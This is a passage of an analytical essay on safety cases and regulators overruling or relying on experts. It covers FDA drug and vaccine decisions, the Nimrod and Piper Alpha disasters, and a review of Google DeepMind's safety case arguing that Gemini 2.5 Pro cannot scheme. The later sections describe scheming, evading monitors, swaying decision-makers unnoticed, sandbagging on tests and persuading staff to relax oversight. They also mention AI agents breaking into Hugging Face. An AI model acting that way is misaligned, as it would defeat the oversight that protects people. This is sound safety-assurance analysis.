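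Marks's first approval of Elevidys rested partly on a willingness to tolerate more uncertainty, which he stated openly while accepting most of the reviewers' findings. But he also made a factual claim, that the 4- and 5-year-olds had benefited, and the effect shrank by nearly half when Study 301 tested it. In 2024 he wrote that he had come to "a different conclusion regarding the overall interpretation of the data". This was mainly a factual disagreement with the people who had analysed the data in most detail, so he needed stronger arguments than an appeal to unmet need.

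Reviewers make value judgments too. The 5% significance threshold is a convention about how much risk of approving a useless drug to accept, and no trial could prove that 5% is right for a fatal childhood disease. Staff who reject a drug because its main measure missed that threshold are partly applying a policy on risk. Holding companies to the measure they chose in advance is usually a good policy, because a company that chose after seeing the results could often find one that looked successful.

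Accepting uncertainty is also easier to defend if a later trial can reverse the decision. Study 301 was supposed to be that trial for Elevidys, but the FDA extended the approval after the trial failed on its main measure. Two other Sarepta drugs for Duchenne, which received accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021, did not significantly improve movement in their confirmatory trial. The FDA has still agreed to consider them for full approval and is due to decide by 28 February 2027, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*.

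### Overruling staff to restrict a product

Marks left the FDA in 2025 under pressure from Kennedy, the health secretary. His successor, Vinay Prasad, had criticised the Elevidys approvals before joining the agency, and he soon overruled staff to restrict vaccines they had planned to approve more widely. Reviewers planned to approve two COVID-19 vaccines, from Novavax and Moderna, for everyone aged 12 and over (Marshall Independent, *FDA vaccine official restricted COVID vaccine approvals*, 2025). In *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2025), Prasad limited Novavax's vaccine to people aged 65 and over and to those aged 12 to 64 with a condition that put them at high risk. He also restricted Moderna's, and in July he overruled reviewers again over an older Moderna vaccine for children.

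The Washington Examiner's *Top FDA official rejects COVID-19 vaccines, citing unknown risks* (2025) reports that about 30 FDA vaccine officials had signed off on the first two. Prasad argued that COVID-19 had become less dangerous, so for people not at high risk, even rare harms, "both known and unknown", were now more likely to outweigh the benefits.

Much of this is a judgment about acceptable risk, and it makes sense to demand more certainty about a vaccine for healthy people than about a treatment for dying boys. But how often the vaccine causes harm and how ill healthy adults become without it are factual questions, and the reviewers' views deserve more weight there. Unknown harms are harder to deal with because no reviewer can produce data to rule them out, though the possibility of unknown harms would justify restricting any new product.

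A mistaken restriction on a vaccine rarely comes to light, because nobody can identify the people who caught an illness that the vaccine would have prevented. A hospital's mistake in keeping a harmless patient is similarly hard to detect.

In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine. Stat reported that Prasad had overruled David Kaslow, head of the vaccine office, and other staff who wanted to begin a review, while the health department said there was a "diverse set of conclusions" among them, according to CIDRAP's *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application*. A senior FDA official defended the refusal, saying Moderna should have compared its vaccine with the best one available for older people. Moderna's main trial used a standard-dose vaccine as the comparison, though the company also supplied data on a high-dose one. Because the FDA turned the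 application away before any review, it had no staff reviews to publish, and outsiders could not compare the two sides' arguments as they could for Elevidys.

The FDA soon reversed itself and accepted the application after Moderna changed its proposal, seeking accelerated approval for people aged 65 and over and promising another study in older adults.

By mid-2026 Prasad and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, had left, and BioSpace reported signs that the agency was becoming less strict about rare disease treatments. The FDA had wanted uniQure, a company developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, to run a trial in which some patients underwent sham surgery. It has now agreed to consider instead an early trial that compares treated patients with outside data.

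## The RAF Nimrod: a safety case that missed a fatal fault

The FDA's reviewers reanalyse a drug company's data themselves, but British regulators of oil platforms and railways have put more of the work on the operator, who must write a safety case and persuade the regulator to accept it. Britain's Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. The best-known failure of the method is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane. The manufacturer wrote most of it, and the ministry and an outside adviser approved it. In 2006 all 14 people on board one of the planes died in a fire caused by a hazard that the manufacturer had listed but never properly assessed.

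### Piper Alpha and the duty to argue for safety

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate, a flammable liquid, leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, after maintenance work on a pump and its safety valve. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms then ruptured and fed the fire. According to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, 167 men died within two hours and 61 survived, some by jumping 175 feet from the helicopter deck into the sea.

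Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. The first of his 106 recommendations, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the operator of every installation should have to submit a safety case to the regulator. Until then, safety regulation in industries like this had mostly meant following detailed rules about equipment. An operator could satisfy every rule about its own valves without considering what would happen if a neighbour's pipeline burst.

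Parliament's new regulations took effect in 1993. After a transitional period ending on 30 November 1995, nobody could legally run an offshore installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. The operator had to show that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk of major accidents to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable.

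Engineers shorten this standard to ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". It goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal miner's death, and it requires a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. Suppose a barrier at the quarry's crossing would cut the yearly chance of a death there from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and would last 20 years. It would prevent 0.018 deaths on average, so if preventing a death is worth £2 million, the barrier is worth £36,000. The quarry must buy it for £10,000 and probably also for £50,000, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, but it need not spend £1 million.

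Engineers can't do this sum for a hazard that nobody has rated, so they keep a hazard log, a running list of everything that could go wrong and what they have done about it. Under MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, staff must never delete a hazard, only mark it as closed, and must keep the log for as long as the system exists. Engineers build the safety case mainly from this log. The mechanic's point about the dummy's reflective vest would stay open in the quarry's log until somebody tested the truck on a dummy without a vest.

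### The fuel and the hot pipe

The Nimrod was a military version of the Comet, an early jet airliner. The first one, serial number XV230, joined the RAF in October 1969. Ducts carrying air at about 400°C ran through the lower fuselage, close to fuel tanks and pipes.

The manufacturers made the danger worse in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct, which carried hot air across the plane between the engines, in about 1969. Hawker Siddeley's successor, British Aerospace, added a branch to the duct in about 1979. In about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, which could make a tank overflow.

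On 2 September 2006, XV230 refuelled in flight during a mission over Afghanistan. A fire then broke out in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression, and the plane exploded. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, but investigators had photographs and the plane's recording equipment. An RAF board of inquiry concluded that fuel had probably reached the hot duct and caught fire.

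The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) in October. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source.

### Who wrote the safety case and who accepted it

BAE Systems, which had absorbed British Aerospace, wrote the first two parts of the safety case. Its customer, the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet, did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*.

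BAE's engineers listed the hot duct as a fire hazard, numbered H73. But when BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of the open hazards, BAE had only vaguely recommended further work. In his executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the job, and that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.

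The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the key meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

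The ministry's team then had to deal with the open hazards itself. It rated H73 "tolerable", a rating Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong. In November 2004, four months before the team finished, a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave considered the burst a wake-up call, but the fleet kept flying with the same hazard.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. This conclusion benefits from hindsight, and he needed new evidence to identify the refuelling overflow as the most likely source of the fuel. But the engineers did not have to predict how the fuel would escape. They only had to notice that fuel and a 400°C duct shared a bay without fire suppression, most of which BAE had already written down.

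BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009). BAE's presentation was misleading, but the ministry's team had BAE's reports and could have found out about the unfinished work by reading them, unlike the FAA officials whom Boeing never told about the stronger MCAS.

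### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork to confirm that belief.

A long record is some evidence of safety, but less than it seems. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. At 95% confidence, this rules out only rates above about one fire per 100,000 hours, which is a hundred times the rate the FAA's guidance allows for a "hazardous" failure. Part of the Nimrod's record also predated changes to the aircraft and its use. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old when the safety case was being prepared, and the RAF was flying the planes hard over Iraq and Afghanistan. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, which was a warning, but people had got used to it.

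In Haddon-Cave's phrase, the ministry's team "outsourced its thinking", but it had reasons to trust the other two organisations. BAE's predecessors had built the plane, and QinetiQ was supposed to check BAE's work. But QinetiQ accepted BAE's account of that work. Goldman's point about dependent opinions applies almost exactly, since an adviser who signs without reading would have signed whether or not H73 was under control. The several signatures therefore gave the ministry's team little more evidence than BAE's unfinished analysis.

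The safety case also relied on the wrong experts, or at least too narrow a group of them. BAE's engineers knew the aircraft's design, but the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base in Scotland, knew its condition after decades of leaks and repairs. The Kinloss staff took no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

The ministry's team was also short of time. In 1998 an RAF review warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod force, but the warning was dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, reports that the ministry then told its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20% within about five years, reorganised it repeatedly and abolished several posts and audits that had protected airworthiness. The Nimrod team's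 leader said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him. The Nimrod was also due to retire, and XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006 if its replacement had not been late.

Haddon-Cave thought these pressures explained but did not excuse the team's failures. He rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he blamed structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. He also disagreed with the coroner's recommendation to ground the fleet until the ministry had made certain repairs, and thought it rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP.

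### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the safety case method encourages failures like this one. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that confirmation bias will lead people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

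The quarry engineer's staged crossings support the claim that the truck detects people no better than the claim that it detects vests. A mechanic trying to prove the truck dangerous would have tested it without the vest on the first morning.

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. It says Haddon-Cave's report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, which is only partly fair to him. He did say that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people false confidence, but he blamed the way the ministry used them and wanted to keep the method, which he called "invaluable" when properly used.

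Leveson is also concerned that if the applicant frames the argument, the regulator may begin to think like the applicant instead of opposing it. The law professor Rena Steinzor makes a related criticism, that a safety case is only as good as the culture of the regulator reading it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists her criticism alongside confirmation bias.

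### The defenders' reply

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias exists. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, for example, reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. (That premise was true for the Nimrod, because BAE wrote the safety case decades after the plane's design was finished.) Defenders answer that somebody independent must attack the argument. Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York, lists seven traps, one of which is that organisations have people who can write a safety case but lack people with the skill to challenge it.

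Some defenders of safety cases doubt that they are more prone to confirmation bias than other methods. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if confirmation bias was such a problem, the FAA's engineering representatives at aircraft manufacturers didn't suffer from it "in spades". Boeing's engineers later appeared to do so on the 737 MAX, when they kept their assumption about pilots after a test pilot had contradicted it. This weakens Ladkin's example but supports his broader argument, since people can fall into the bias without writing a safety case. Another contributor, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases, though that is one person's impression.

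The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so a call for independent review needs to say what independence involves. QinetiQ was a separate company, but it never clarified its role, and nobody there had to list objections. The ministry's team also failed to properly appoint an independent safety auditor. A useful critic has to read the evidence, look for faults, and either be able to delay the approval or have a decision-maker who takes the objections seriously. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case read the evidence and looked for faults, but could not delay the approval.

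Auditors don't always provide this kind of challenge either. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision in London, which killed 31 people. Railway companies also needed safety cases, and he heard much the same complaints that Haddon-Cave would make eight years later. Companies hired consultants to write the documents, which one senior railway inspector called "completely ineffective". A former inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

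Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff. He wanted the documents to be short and to concentrate on the main hazards. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because authors who must show that a system is safe may be tempted to leave out its risks, but they have to discuss those risks to show that they are under control.

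Bringing the work in-house would have given the Nimrod's maintenance staff a say, but it would also have made the customer's own employees the internal experts. They too might have wanted the plane to keep flying, so an outside critic would still have been necessary.

The military accepted much of this, but not the new name. The regulation *RA1205 Issue 8* still requires an "Air System Safety Case" for every military aircraft, which must show that the aircraft is both safe to operate and being operated safely. Anyone who had checked the Nimrod's safety case against that requirement would have had to ask about the aircraft's old couplings and frequent refuelling.

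### Do safety-case regimes reduce accidents?

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) concluded that the offshore rules were improving how the industry managed safety and that there was "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". Managers generally supported the idea of a safety case, and workers said they felt more confident. HSE expected companies to have spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995.

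HSE was judging its own rules, although it hired Aberdeen University researchers to survey the companies so that managers would speak more freely. The surveys measured opinion, and the managers could not separate the effect of better safety management from other causes of fewer accidents. Of the 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve credited mainly the Cullen report. Some managers thought the shock of Piper Alpha had done more than any regulation. The government had also separately ordered companies in 1989 to fit emergency valves to pipelines.

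The claim that risk had fallen is weaker than it sounds because HSE took its figures from the risk calculations in a limited number of safety cases. It was therefore using the operators' own estimates to judge whether the operators' documents worked. An operator as complacent as the Nimrod team would also have reported a low risk. Some managers doubted the calculations, and companies often hired contractors to do them. HSE left the analysis of accident statistics to a possible later study.

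Accident statistics might not settle the question either, because disasters are too rare. Suppose the North Sea would average one disaster like Piper Alpha every 20 years without safety cases and one every 40 years with them. The chance of 30 years without a disaster would be about 22% without safety cases and 47% with them. Thirty years without a disaster would therefore only roughly double the odds that the rules had halved the risk, and better equipment could explain that record just as well. Smaller events, such as gas leaks, happen often enough to produce useful statistics, but a platform with few leaks may still be badly prepared for a large one.

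## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, and its outside review

Scheming means that a model covertly pursues a goal its developers would not want. A scheming model might behave well whenever it expects people to be watching, so good behaviour in tests cannot rule scheming out. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025), Mary Phuong and eight colleagues at Google DeepMind instead made a safety case based on the model's abilities. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, could not scheme well enough to do severe harm even if its goals were bad. In April 2026, a team of outsiders published a review that went through every step of the argument and found gaps in almost every part.

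### The inability argument

Phuong and colleagues argued that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers', would need two abilities to cause severe harm. The first is stealth, the skill of getting around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows what it is and how people deploy and monitor it, and can use that knowledge. They then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. This inability argument avoids the harder task of proving what goals a model has.

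They considered a model used by the company's own staff that might sabotage code, research or decisions. They set the threshold for stealth so high by analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under comparable oversight would also need exceptional skill.

If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them. Suppose tests make a decision-maker 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If a single flaw in the testing could undermine both judgments, that chance could be as high as 10%. If either ability alone were enough, the relevant risk would instead be the chance that the model has at least one, which is 19% if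 the judgments are independent.

The evidence came from sixteen tests. Five measured stealth, such as whether the model could cover its tracks, slip prohibited content past a monitor or sway a person's decision unnoticed. Eleven measured situational awareness, mostly by giving the model a task it could finish only by noticing and changing a restriction in its own environment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and failed the awareness tests by the standard Phuong and colleagues had set. Other results were less clear. People who attempted the five stealth tasks did not outperform the model on two of them, and in the test of swaying decisions, current models succeeded undetected 35% to 56% of the time. Phuong and colleagues wrote that readers should take the human scores "with a pinch of salt" and called their own pass marks "somewhat arbitrary". They still concluded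 that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, and expected this to hold for its immediate successors for up to four months.

### Rebuilding one step of the case

Phuong and colleagues drew their argument as a diagram of claims, arguments and evidence, a notation that safety engineers use to show what each conclusion rests on. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the parts. A claim asserts a property of something, such as "The train is safe". Evidence is a record that establishes a relevant fact. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence, or smaller claims, to the claim above. A side claim gives a further reason why the rule applies. Here is the step about stealth in that form:

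- **Claim:** A misaligned model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm.
- **Argument:** Substitute models for employees, so that whatever holds for people under ordinary oversight also holds for models.
- **Side claims:** Models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight, and the company watches them at least as closely.
- **Smaller claim:** People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, except perhaps the most skilled.
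- **Evidence:** Threat modelling and examples.

Many safety cases leave out side claims, which justify the steps of the argument, even though the argument often depends mostly on them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby devised a stricter version of the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Authors build the case from five standard kinds of step, justify each step with side claims, and record the defeaters they considered, partly to counter their own confirmation bias. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the support for it fails, whether or not the claim is true. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), assessors check that the argument is sound, search for defeaters and try to resolve them, and then decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts.

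One defeater on the list is that people may not be able to review the volume of code a model writes. Suppose a company's programmers submit 100 changes a week, and reviewers read every change carefully and catch 90% of any sabotage. If a model then submits 1,000 changes a week and the reviewers still have time to read only 100, each sabotaged change has a 10% chance of being read carefully and a 9% chance of being caught. The chance that sabotage succeeds rises from 10% to 91%, even if the model is no stealthier than an employee. This undercuts the substitution of models for employees, even if the smaller claim about employees is true.

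The company could refute the defeater by showing that its reviewers keep up with the model's changes. It could limit how many changes the model may submit and narrow the claim to match. Or it could estimate the remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable. Until it does one of these, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe. Some engineers prefer to count resolved defeaters, writing 5|20 when they have resolved five of 20. But nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and a single unresolved one can be enough to make a case fail.

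Phuong and colleagues had thought of this defeater themselves. They called the defeaters they listed important but judged that the case would hold in the near future. They did not estimate the risk or say why it was acceptable. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for dismissing a defeater so that a reviewer can check it. When Barrett and colleagues later tried to reuse the argument, they dropped the comparison with employees because nobody could measure it. They proposed instead to plant harmful changes in the code and count how many the company's checks catch.

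### How the outsiders worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* came from a six-person team drawn from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce; City St George's, University of London; and SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. Stephen Barrett led the team, which included Bloomfield. Each member worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four months of one person's work in all. Some had never worked on a safety case before.

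The outside reviewers had very little access. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the safety case's top claim before they started, and it could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they worked from public documents, mainly the safety case, the company's safety policy and the model card (a short document published with the model). They did not test the model or see the company's risk assessments.

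After studying the method, each team member read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just follow the group. The team then examined which decision the case was meant to support and what it covered. Two members checked the logic, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team drew its own model of the system, identified four ways the system could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case did not justify its conclusion.

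Together, the review team's members noticed many of the faults on the first reading, and those with more experience in AI testing and safety engineering noticed more. The team thought that with close contact with Google DeepMind, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. A regulator that cannot spare four months of work might therefore learn a good deal from a few experienced readers in a week.

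The reviewers had interests of their own. Bloomfield co-created the method they applied, and the team wanted to show that outside review is worthwhile. The team also set out to prove the system unsafe, as Leveson recommends, so it was about as likely to overstate faults as the case's authors were to overlook them. But the reviewers quoted the passages they objected to, so readers can check the objections, and they praised the authors for publishing the tests and for explaining their reasoning more clearly than most developers do.

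### What they found

The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release. The model card cites it, but the company's safety policy calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was only research, the reviewers were harsh to judge it by the standards of a deployment decision. If the company's leaders relied on it, they accepted an argument whose authors had left important objections open.

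Several terms in the safety case were unclear. Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm, and Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within one laboratory or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The top claim in the diagram was also broader than the text. It ruled out severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model, while the text discussed only harm through scheming.

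The meaning of "system" was also unclear. The reviewers' model of it had eleven components, including the software that lets the language model take actions, its memory, its access to tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. Google DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model itself. The other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, if a company gives the model passwords and a description of the network, it does not need the awareness to find them.

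The reviewers also disputed the premise that a model needs both stealth and awareness. A model with stealth but no awareness might find everything it needs in its instructions, and one with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. In these cases, the 19% in the example above is a better guide than the 1%. One of the reviewers' four routes to harm requires neither ability. In it, an employee gives a coding agent too much access, a code reviewer approves a bad change, and customers of Google's cloud service lose their systems. Google DeepMind could reply that this is an accident, not scheming, but the diagram's top claim makes no exception for accidents.

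The reviewers cited real disasters to dispute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither required stealth. The CrowdStrike example is strong because a saboteur could in principle have made the same change and called it a mistake. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. They also cited the French bank Société Générale, where a trader's bets cost billions of euros. Because he concealed them, the case is better evidence of how much stealth an insider needs than of whether he needs any.

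The tests provided narrower evidence than they appeared to. The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests gave real support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, and that two gave weak evidence against it. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish the task without changing a configuration file.

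The reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which is Goldman's test for a second opinion. If a model without situational awareness were twice as likely to fail each test as a model with it, eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by 2,048. The reviewers thought the eleven tests amounted to about three independent ones, which would multiply the odds by only eight. A model might also fail because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. The reviewers thought exact numbers would be too subjective to publish. They rated the results as "moderate confirmation" that the model does badly on such tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacks the abilities it would need in real use.

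A more awkward problem is that a model with the awareness the tests look for might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found that the safety case gave no argument for ruling it out.

More broadly, the reviewers doubted that such tests could be enough on their own for a decision this serious. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a disaster happens less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without one, or some 340,000 years. That comparison is not quite fair to an inability argument, which concerns what a system can do at all rather than how often it goes wrong. Weighing a toy truck is enough to show that it is too light to hurt anyone, but the only evidence that Gemini lacked an ability was that it had not shown it.

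The team lists 20 defeaters, or objections to the safety case, and credits Google DeepMind with having already raised ten of them. Some of those the outside reviewers added, such as the unclear definitions and the untested parts of the system, are easy for insiders to miss because they already know what they mean by "internal deployment" and how their colleagues use the model.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers say their counter-cases are meant to show that the conclusion lacks support, not that severe harm will occur.

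### Who should sign

The reviewers recommended that when a company uses a safety case to justify a deployment, it should list itself as the author instead of named employees, because the organisation takes responsibility for the release. People also find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues and to take criticism, and both problems are more likely when a case is published under nine researchers' names. Named authors have more reason to defend the case against a good objection.

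A company's signature on a safety case can hide the fact that no particular person understood it. Three organisations, for example, backed the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The company could still be the author of the safety case, with a named executive answering for the decision to rely on it.

The reviewers also wanted developers to state which decision a safety case supports, when the case expires and which changes to the model would invalidate it. They asked for a hazard log, and for trusted outsiders to have access to run tests and read logs of the model's behavior. In their third counter-case, they also argued that good test results are not enough if the company is badly run. A developer may change the model after testing it, or commercial pressure may weaken oversight when nobody has the authority to veto a release. But one round of review took them three months, and they left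 open whether a faster one is possible for companies in a hurry to release.

### Does the inability claim still hold in late 2026?

The 2025 safety case had, by its authors' own estimate, expired before the review appeared. Developers also have commercial reasons to build the abilities it assumes are missing. An agent that understands its situation does better work, and a chatbot that can tell what its users believe is more helpful. Some skills behind stealth, such as creative planning, are also useful in a product. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks these abilities therefore gets weaker as the company improves the model.

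In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues wrote that inability arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They pointed to the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in July when breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Under the terms of the 2025 case, that incident does not settle the matter. The agents ran on another company's models, and people found out, so it does not prove top human-level stealth. A break-in alone also falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm. The incident does more to undermine the premise that a model must be extremely stealthy to be a serious threat, since these agents did real damage even though people found out. The 2025 scores can't show how the models of late 2026 would do on the same tests. But for models clearly weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many companies use, the argument is as good as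 it was.

If a developer cannot argue that its model is incapable of harmful scheming, it can argue control, meaning that its monitoring and restrictions would prevent harm even if the model schemed, or alignment, meaning that the model has acceptable goals. Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that argues alignment for use in any setting. They think the 2025 case was already partly a control argument, because it depended on oversight inside Google. Customers who buy access to Gemini get the model without that oversight, so they cannot simply adopt Google DeepMind's conclusion.

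### A record of what the decision-maker takes on trust

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues, again including Bloomfield, proposed that the person who has to act on such a document should write a Personal Understanding Statement. Its main claim is that this person understands enough to make a particular decision. The four supporting claims are that the decision-maker understands the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of a wrong decision, and why this is the right decision to be making at all. The labels of direct grasp and warranted deference, and the register of gaps, are part of this statement.

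The decision-maker then has to show this understanding by reasoning through the argument, explaining it, predicting how it would change if the facts changed, challenging it, and saying how to revise it. In one test, an expert plants errors in an analysis of the system without saying how many. In another, the decision-maker explains the system without notes to a colleague, who must then describe its hazards correctly. Someone who had only skimmed the summary would probably fail both tests.

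Four team members ran the trial on the invented robotics company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and which wants a coding agent that runs on Gemini 2.5. The team first concluded that RobotCorp couldn't rely on Google DeepMind's safety case, because the case assumed Google's oversight and its defeaters were still unresolved. The reviewers had also read "severe harm" as starting at $1 billion, while RobotCorp could tolerate no more than $10 million.

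The team therefore limited the agent to product code and planned stricter checks on that code, along with physical limits on the robots that software cannot override. It also narrowed the decision for RobotCorp's head of product development, who would decide only whether to pay for developing these controls and leave deployment for later.

In its safety case, RobotCorp claims that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one injury, at any time in the life of the products. The team allotted half of this risk to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes, and a quarter to scheming.

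The register of things the decision-maker does not understand includes how the team arrived at 1 in 10,000. The decision-maker's grasp of this is listed as "not at all", and the decision is listed as depending on it.

The head of product development therefore cannot simply leave the gap open. She is not a statistician, but she cannot give a reason for deferring on the figure. The same team's list of defeaters records that nobody derived it, so there is no expert whose understanding she could rely on. She could ask the safety team to work out what the number implies. If the company renewed the claim every three months for 25 years, it would accept the risk 100 times, and the chance of at least one unacceptable harm would be about 1%. She could compare that with the risk RobotCorp already accepts from code that people write. If the team still could not justify the figure, then under the register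 she should withhold the decision.

Other gaps matter less. The decision-maker doesn't know how Gemini works inside, but only needs to know what it does, so the register records this gap and requires no action. Nobody is sure that RobotCorp could find and recall faulty code in robots it has already sold. The register marks this gap as unimportant for the funding decision but essential for deployment. Rating gaps separately for each decision is probably the method's most useful feature, because it stops a funding approval from becoming a deployment approval without anyone looking at the gaps again.

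Barrett and colleagues did not try the tests on real decision-makers or take the tests themselves. Each of the four members handled one of the four parts, and for one part they never wrote the main claim. They report that writing the statements made them admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built. One member felt uneasy because the argument seemed so complete, and warned that people may feel they understand a good argument before they do. These reports are encouraging, but the members were volunteers with no product to ship. An executive under pressure could fill in the same forms carelessly. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker or the project group should mark some of the answers themselves.

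They also leave open how deference works down a chain. A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each is right to trust the next person 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three judgments will be right only about 73% of the time. The chief executive can inspect only the first link.

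## Anthropic: staff judgment on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

Since late 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has faced a real version of RobotCorp's problem. Its tests for one dangerous ability, doing AI research, no longer gave it much information, so it began to ask its own staff. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might help build its successors faster than people could check them for other dangers.

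### Who decides, and what follows from the decision

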